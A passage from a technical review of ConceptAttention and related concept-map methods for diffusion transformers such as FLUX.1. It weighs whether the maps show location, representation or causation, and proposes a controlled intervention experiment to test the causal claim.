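Chakraborty and colleagues also point out that their refinement never queries the network and could work with scores and features from other architectures. The scores and features can also come from different networks. *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) takes class scores from CLIP and self-attention between patches from Stable Diffusion 2, which is run without a text prompt. Because the generator never receives the class names, a good mask can't show that the generator links a name with a region. A refined ConceptAttention map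 is ambiguous in the same way, but less so, because some of its shape comes from a grouping of patches that doesn't depend on the word.

Removing leakage can even make a map describe the network less accurately. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026), which deals with leakage in generators of video with sound, cites earlier work that traces leakage in image generation to attention layers blending the features of similar subjects. If FLUX.1 gives a tiger some of the lion's features, a "lion" map that partly covers the tiger correctly shows where lion features are present. A cleaner map would match the human outline better but hide the mixing. Scoring the generated and web pictures in Zhang and Zhang's dataset separately would be a first step in distinguishing this mixing from errors in the map, since only the generated pictures can contain features that the model blended.

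Of these methods, AnchorDiff reveals the least about what the generator associates with a word, because the word determines only one patch, the anchor. A graph that is the same for every word determines the rest of the map. If "lion" and "mane" had the same anchor, their maps would be identical, even if the network represented the two concepts in different parts of the picture.

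## Do the maps explain how the image was generated?

A user who generates a picture of a dog with FLUX.1, and gets a map that neatly covers the animal, could make three claims about that map. The location claim is that it marks where the dog is. The representation claim is that it shows what FLUX.1 represents at each patch. The causal claim is that it shows which features inside FLUX.1 produced the dog's pixels. Each claim needs different evidence:

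| Claim | What would support it | Evidence for ConceptAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Overlap with hand-drawn outlines | Strong for single objects, weaker for crowded scenes |
| Representation | Maps that depend on what the network has learned about the word | Good, but with few controls |
| Cause | Changing the highlighted features changes the object | No published test appears to exist |

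An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a person would mark, and faithful if it agrees with what the model used to produce its output. Segmentation scores measure plausibility, and a map can be plausible without being faithful. For the prompt "a harbour at dawn", FLUX.1 might draw several boats, and a "boat" map could outline all of them perfectly. But the word "boat" can't have caused them, because it isn't in the prompt. The likely cause is "harbour", whose map might also cover the water and the quay. A faithful map can also look wrong, which may be true of DAAM's spread-out maps for adjectives.

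### The case for the maps

ConceptAttention uses FLUX.1's own trained weights to produce both the patches' outputs and the concept vectors. When the map highlights the dog, the outputs of the dog's patches must differ from those of the background in a way that relates to the word "dog". This is direct evidence for the representation claim. We learn nothing about FLUX.1 when Segment Anything outlines the dog, because a different network produces the outline.

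The patches' outputs also feed into the image stream, so the map reads vectors on the path that leads to the picture.

ConceptAttention can also make maps from these vectors at every denoising step while FLUX.1 is generating an image. A map from an early step that predicts where the dog will later appear would be better evidence than a map of the finished picture, because the dog isn't visible at the early step. He et al. got useful masks after a single denoising step, but their editing models had a clean copy of the picture to work from. Nobody seems to have measured how well ConceptAttention's early maps predict the final layout.

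An accurate map also suggests that information about the object is easy to extract, since the last step is only a dot product, which Helbling and colleagues call a linear projection. This step is less simple than the linear probes researchers often use to study networks, which use one fixed direction per concept for every image. ConceptAttention's direction for "dog" depends on the image, and without that dependence the maps were hardly better than chance. The results therefore show only that the dog's patches are easy to find with a direction that already contains information from the image. A trained probe might find a single direction for "dog" in FLUX.1 that works for every image, but these results don't show that one exists.

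Helbling and colleagues conclude that the maps shed light on how a diffusion model "sees" an image, which is a claim about the model's representations. In their introduction, they more ambitiously present the problem as the hidden process that connects a prompt to a picture, and say their method gives insight into it. Their experiments support the claim in the conclusion much better than the one in the introduction.

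### Why an accurate map may not show a cause

The most obvious objection to a causal reading is that concept tokens can't affect the image, however bright their maps are.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes a similar problem in systems that score how abnormal the events in a video are. Some of these systems write an explanation in a separate branch whose output isn't used to compute the score. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev prompted one such system to ignore a person in a robbery video, the written explanation changed, but the score stayed nearly the same.

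ConceptAttention's concept stream is also a side branch, but the objection only partly succeeds. A concept vector could still pick out a component of the patches' outputs that shapes the image, just as a thermometer can track the heat that melts ice without supplying that heat. Whether the component it measures does shape the image is a separate question.

That component might not affect the image. In the earlier example, a patch had the output (1.5, 1.1) and a share of 0.73 for "dog" and 0.27 for "grass". If later layers used only the first coordinate, lowering the second from 1.1 to −1.9 would cut the share for "dog" to less than 0.01 without changing any pixels. The map would then reflect real information in the output that the rest of the network ignored. Real outputs have 3,072 coordinates, and we can't tell from segmentation scores which combinations of them later layers use.

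ConceptAttention can also map words that aren't in the prompt, such as "sky" for "A man on the beach", and the map may well be accurate. But FLUX.1 could have drawn the sky because of "beach", because most outdoor pictures have one, or because the random noise happened to make one more likely. The map looks the same in all three cases. Nor does a map show whether a word that is in the prompt caused something to appear. In "a sheepdog guarding its flock", the word "flock" alone might be enough to produce sheep, and a good map for "sheep" would not reveal this.

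The benchmarks can't establish whether the maps explain how an image was generated, because they use photographs, which the model didn't generate. Baniecki and colleagues also used an empty prompt in their main tests, so those maps couldn't show how a prompt influenced anything.

However, these tests resemble FLUX.1's training, which also used real images mixed with noise. The model's predicted velocity gives an estimate of the clean image. A faithful map should mark the features this estimate depends on, and researchers could use photographs to test whether it does.

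The choice of timestep is a more serious limitation. At timestep 500, which Helbling and colleagues use, the network can recognise a dog that is already in the image. When FLUX.1 generates a picture, there is no dog at the start, and the network has to determine where one will go. The coarse layout tends to form in the early, noisy steps, where the maps segment photographs less well. The best evidence for the maps therefore comes from a stage when the object's position is probably already settled.

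### When a prompted object is missing

Image generators sometimes leave out an object requested in the prompt. A map for the missing word could help diagnose the error, but the map is easy to misread.

Take the prompt "a dog and a cat on a lawn", and suppose that FLUX.1 draws only the dog. The table gives possible dot products for two kinds of patch, with the shares after the softmax in brackets:

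| Patch | dog | cat | grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the dog | 2.0 (0.57) | 1.5 (0.35) | 0.0 (0.08) |
| On the lawn | 0.0 (0.11) | 0.0 (0.11) | 2.0 (0.79) |

The "cat" map is about three times as bright on the dog as on the lawn. If the dog fills 30% of the picture, the map's mean is 0.18, and thresholding at that mean gives a perfect outline of the dog, labeled "cat". Assigning each patch to its highest-scoring word avoids this particular error, because "cat" isn't the highest-scoring word for any patch.

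Even a correct reading of the maps leaves several explanations possible. FLUX.1 may never have represented a cat at any patch, or it may have represented one in the early steps and lost it later. It may have merged the cat with the dog, in which case the "cat" values on the dog are accurate. It may also have kept some information about a cat that had no effect on the pixels. Maps from each denoising step could show whether the "cat" values rose and then fell, but they couldn't distinguish a cat merged with the dog from concept leakage.

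The closest evidence comes from other models. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) reports how often a concept appears in the picture when it is inserted into the prompt partway through generation in Stable Diffusion XL, a U-Net model. The word's attention map tended to be clear and focused where insertion usually worked, and was weaker and less coherent where it usually failed. This suggests that a faint map can indicate a missing object. But the comparison relies on example images, and each map is an average over all timesteps. A word inserted late is present for fewer of them, which could weaken its map even if the attention in each step is just as strong.

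Other work gives reason for caution, because maps can mark concepts that are absent. Jun and colleagues' map for "breaking" marked an egg that never broke. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports similar false positives in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that takes images and text as input. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the heat maps for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog, though there was no person.

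Goldberg and colleagues also found a possible remedy, which is to use only the highest few scores in an image. These were a much better sign that a concept was present than the heat map as a whole. On COCO, detecting concepts from these scores gave an F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all patches and 0.69 for asking the model. The same approach might work for FLUX.1 with dot products from before the softmax, since the softmax removes the absolute strength of the match. The threshold would have to be set using pictures with and without the object, and the hardest test would be generated pictures in which a requested cat failed to appear.

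### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could often give a text classifier the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that altering the weights by hand for one input proves little, because a model learns them together with its other parts. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Baniecki and colleagues cite growing evidence of attention's limits but still call attention "a practical tool for locating concepts in diffusion transformers". The dispute doesn't threaten that claim, which is about where concepts appear in the image rather than why the model generated it.

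*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for MM-DiTs. It studied the tokens that receive the most attention in Stable Diffusion 3. In layer 12, the top token for each head received 9.5% of all attention on average. With more than 4,000 tokens, an equal share would be less than 0.025%. If a large share of attention means that a token is important, removing these tokens should damage the picture.

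Wu and Summa blocked attention to the top token in every head of that layer, at every step, and generated images for 553 prompts with the same random noise as before. They measured how well each image matched its prompt with CLIP similarity, which changed by −0.0005 on average, well within the 0.002 that they treated as negligible. But the visible difference in the images was about six times as large as when they blocked the same number of random tokens. The most attended tokens therefore influenced what the image looked like but weren't necessary for it to match the prompt.

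This is good evidence against using the amount of attention as a measure of importance. It is less direct evidence about a map for a specific word. Wu and Summa mostly blocked text tokens near the start of the sequence. They didn't identify these tokens further, and some could be padding. An overall CLIP score can also fail to reflect the loss of a small object.

Output maps avoid part of the problem because they include the value vectors. But the same doubt applies to them, since quite different attention outputs might still lead to similar pictures.

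### General tests of faithfulness

Researchers who explain image classifiers have several tests that go beyond comparing maps with human outlines. No published study appears to have applied these tests to ConceptAttention's maps or to other concept maps from MM-DiTs. Helbling and colleagues report only segmentation scores and example images. Baniecki and colleagues also evaluated their improved maps by segmentation, which they call a proxy.

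The simplest test is weight randomisation, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test replaces the trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

Part of a ConceptAttention map might remain after the weights are randomised, because random weights still tend to give similar patches similar value vectors. The patches of a dog could still form a group, but the link between that group and the word "dog" should disappear. Randomising the text and image weights separately would show how much of a map's quality comes from grouping and how much from the word.

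The test has known flaws. A map of pure noise passes because it differs every time. Binder and colleagues also showed in 2023 that when only the later layers of a network are random, strong activations from the earlier layers still tend to have a strong effect, so even a good map should change only partly. Passing the test also supports the representation claim but not the causal one, because a map can depend on learned weights and still show features that the generator doesn't use.

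Deletion and insertion are closer to a causal test. As *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes them, deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels step by step with a blank or blurred version and records the classifier's probability for the class. If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly. Insertion starts from the blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under its probability curve.

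D'Amicantonio and Bondarev summarise two problems with deletion. First, a picture with a large hole is unlike the pictures the classifier was trained on, so the probability may fall because the picture is strange. ROAR responds to this problem by retraining the classifier on pictures with holes. Second, the shape of the hole can reveal what was removed, since a dog-shaped gap still suggests a dog. ROAD reduces this problem by filling the hole with plausible values.

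A further difficulty for ConceptAttention is that deleting the pixels its "dog" map highlights only tests whether the map locates the dog, and any accurate outline of the dog would pass the same test. With a classifier, deletion can separate where the object is from what the model used, because a classifier can rely on the dog's collar or the surrounding grass. An image generator produces the dog as part of its output, so deleting those pixels doesn't show what the model used to generate the dog.

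Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, keep the two questions apart for image classifiers. Their method first makes a map of where the classifier recognises a concept, such as a yellow beak. It then blanks out that region and computes the relative drop in the class probability:

$$w = \frac{p - p_{\text{masked}}}{p}$$

If the probability of "blackbird" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 without the beak, the beak's weight $w$ is 0.25. A branch could have an equally bright map and a weight of 0. ConceptAttention provides something like the recognition map but has no equivalent of $w$. Elisha and colleagues' weight is also limited, because blanking a region can create the kind of strange picture that ROAR was designed to address.

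Another test is to change the prompt and measure how much the generated image changes. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) applies this test to DAAM-style maps from an earlier diffusion model. It edits a word in the caption of a real COCO image, regenerates the image, and compares the size of the change with the word's total attention. Attention predicted the change less well than conditional mutual information, which measures how much information about the image a word gives the model beyond the rest of the caption.

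The same comparison would work for any ConceptAttention map whose word is in the prompt. It would show whether words with strong maps matter more. Because the comparison reduces each map to a single number, it would not show whether the maps highlight the right patches.

### What interventions have shown in other settings

The most direct way to test a causal claim is to change the features inside the network and see what happens to the image. *Seg4Diff* did this for a whole block of Stable Diffusion 3 by blurring the block's attention to the text, but the blur affected every word at once.

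Bae and colleagues targeted individual concepts in U-Net models by editing directions in the output-value matrices. To find the directions for a style, they compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and ranked the directions by how much they responded to the difference. They could then scale the selected directions by a factor $\alpha$, where 0 removes them and a value above 1 strengthens them.

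Removing the selected directions weakened or eliminated the concept in the pictures, and amplifying them strengthened it, as a causal account would predict. When Bae and colleagues kept only the directions for "neon light" and set all others to zero, the model drew glowing outlines and little else. They also removed the top 20% of directions for nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it with prompts designed to produce nude images. On the I2P prompt set, the share of images in which a detector found nudity fell from 25.0% to 4.2%. On the hardest set, it fell from 97.9% to 41.1%.

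ConceptAttention lacks this kind of evidence. The evidence still doesn't show conclusively how specific the effect is, because Bae and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove the same number of directions at random. They did check that ordinary captions still produced suitable images, which counts against general damage. But they found that removing more than 30% of the directions could degrade the images, so removing 20% may not be harmless either.

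A random control can change the interpretation of such a result. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) includes one for generators that build an image from coarse to fine scales. Changing the 5% of internal locations most closely tied to a concept erased it and left the background largely intact. Changing a random 5% reduced the concept only slightly but seriously damaged the rest of the image, and a score for how well the background matched the prompt fell from 0.312 to 0.264. Without the background score, the small reduction in the concept might have looked like a weaker version of the targeted effect.

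Another worry is that the chosen direction has no meaning of its own and simply disrupts the network. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a check for models that take images as input, which compares the effect of adding a concept's direction with the effect of showing the model a real example of the concept. A ratio near 1 means that the two effects are about the same size, and most categories scored above 0.85. A match in size doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, but an arbitrary disruption would be unlikely to match so well across many concepts.

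Using a concept map as an editing mask is also an intervention, but it is a weak test of the causal claim. If a program repaints only the patches highlighted for "dog" and the dog turns into a fox, the result shows that the map located the dog correctly. An outline from Segment Anything would have worked too. Testing whether the map explains how the image was generated requires changing the specific features that made those patches bright.

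### An experiment that could test the causal claim

The experiment would use FLUX.1 to generate each picture at least twice from the same prompt and random noise. The first run would be normal and would record the patches' outputs, the concept vectors and the "dog" map at every step. The second would weaken the "dog" direction at the highlighted patches during generation. If that direction matters, the dog should disappear or turn into something else.

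The concept vector itself isn't quite the right direction to remove. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so anything that the vectors for "dog" and "grass" have in common has no effect on the map. A better choice is the difference between the "dog" vector and the average of the others, scaled to length one. Calling this direction $u$, the edit is

$$o_x' = o_x - (o_x \cdot u)\,u$$

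The earlier vectors for "dog", (0.6, 1.0), and "grass", (1.4, −1.0), differ by (−0.8, 2.0), so $u$ is about (−0.37, 0.93). The edit moves the patch from (1.5, 1.1) to about (1.67, 0.67). The patch now scores about 1.67 for both words, so its share for "dog" falls from 0.73 to 0.50. The edit removes the preference for "dog" and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

The experiment would apply this edit in each of the ten blocks that the map uses. The directions should come from the first run, because the concept tokens in the second run would attend to patches that the edit has already changed.

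The control edits the same number of patches elsewhere in the picture, such as a copy of the dog's region shifted onto the lawn. The shape should stay the same because the network may repair scattered damage more easily than one large gap. But matching the number of patches isn't enough. A lawn patch with the output (1.6, 0.5) already scores higher for "grass" than for "dog", so the formula would move it by only 0.13, compared with 0.46 for the dog patch, and would make it more like a dog. The control should instead subtract $0.46\,u$ from the lawn patch, so that both patches move equally far in the same direction. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev checked their random deletions in a similar way. Removing relevant content changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing random content, although both disturbed the input features about equally.

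A second control is necessary because the highlighted patches are where the dog is. Almost any large disturbance there could ruin it. The experiment should therefore also edit the highlighted patches along an unrelated direction, such as one for "bicycle", by the same distance. The table shows what three explanations predict:

| Edit | The "dog" direction helps to produce the dog | Any damage at those patches removes the dog | Later layers ignore the direction |
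|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" direction, highlighted patches | Dog lost | Dog lost | Dog kept |
| Unrelated direction, highlighted patches | Dog kept | Dog lost | Dog kept |
| "Dog" direction, control patches | Dog kept | Dog kept | Dog kept |

An object detector could count how often the dog disappears across a few hundred prompts. The test should also measure how much the picture changes from the first one outside the edited patches, and check that other objects in the prompt are still there. If the edit removed the dog in most pictures but also ruined the chair beside it, the result would be weak evidence that the direction is specific to dogs.

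If the dog still appeared after every edit, later layers might not use the "dog" direction, or they might restore it. They could restore it because the patches can still attend to the word "dog" in the prompt, both in the remaining dual-stream blocks and in the 38 single-stream blocks that follow. Measuring the patches' "dog" scores again after each edited block would help to tell these explanations apart, since a quick recovery would suggest that later layers were restoring the direction. It would also be useful to try the reverse edit, adding the direction to patches of empty lawn and checking whether a dog appears there.

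Patches where the map and the outline disagree would be especially informative. In a picture of a lion and a tiger, the "lion" map may partly cover the tiger. If weakening the "lion" direction on the tiger changes its face or fur, the generator was using lion features there, and the map correctly showed them. If nothing changes, the overlap had no detectable effect on the picture, and removing it would make the map more faithful and more plausible.

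Researchers could also test when the edit has an effect by applying it only in the early steps, before the dog is visible, or only in the late ones. If it has an effect only in the late steps, that would suggest that the direction helps fill in a dog whose place is already settled. If it has an effect in the early steps, the direction may also help determine whether a dog appears there.

Even after a positive result, identifying which part of the prompt led to the object requires causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through an intermediate step. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) uses it to find which parts of a U-Net model and its text encoder are responsible for objects, styles and colours. For the harbour picture, one could replace "harbour" with "meadow" in the prompt, so that the boats disappear, and then restore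 only the "boat" direction at the patches where the boats had been. If the boats came back, "harbour" had probably produced them through the features that the "boat" map shows.
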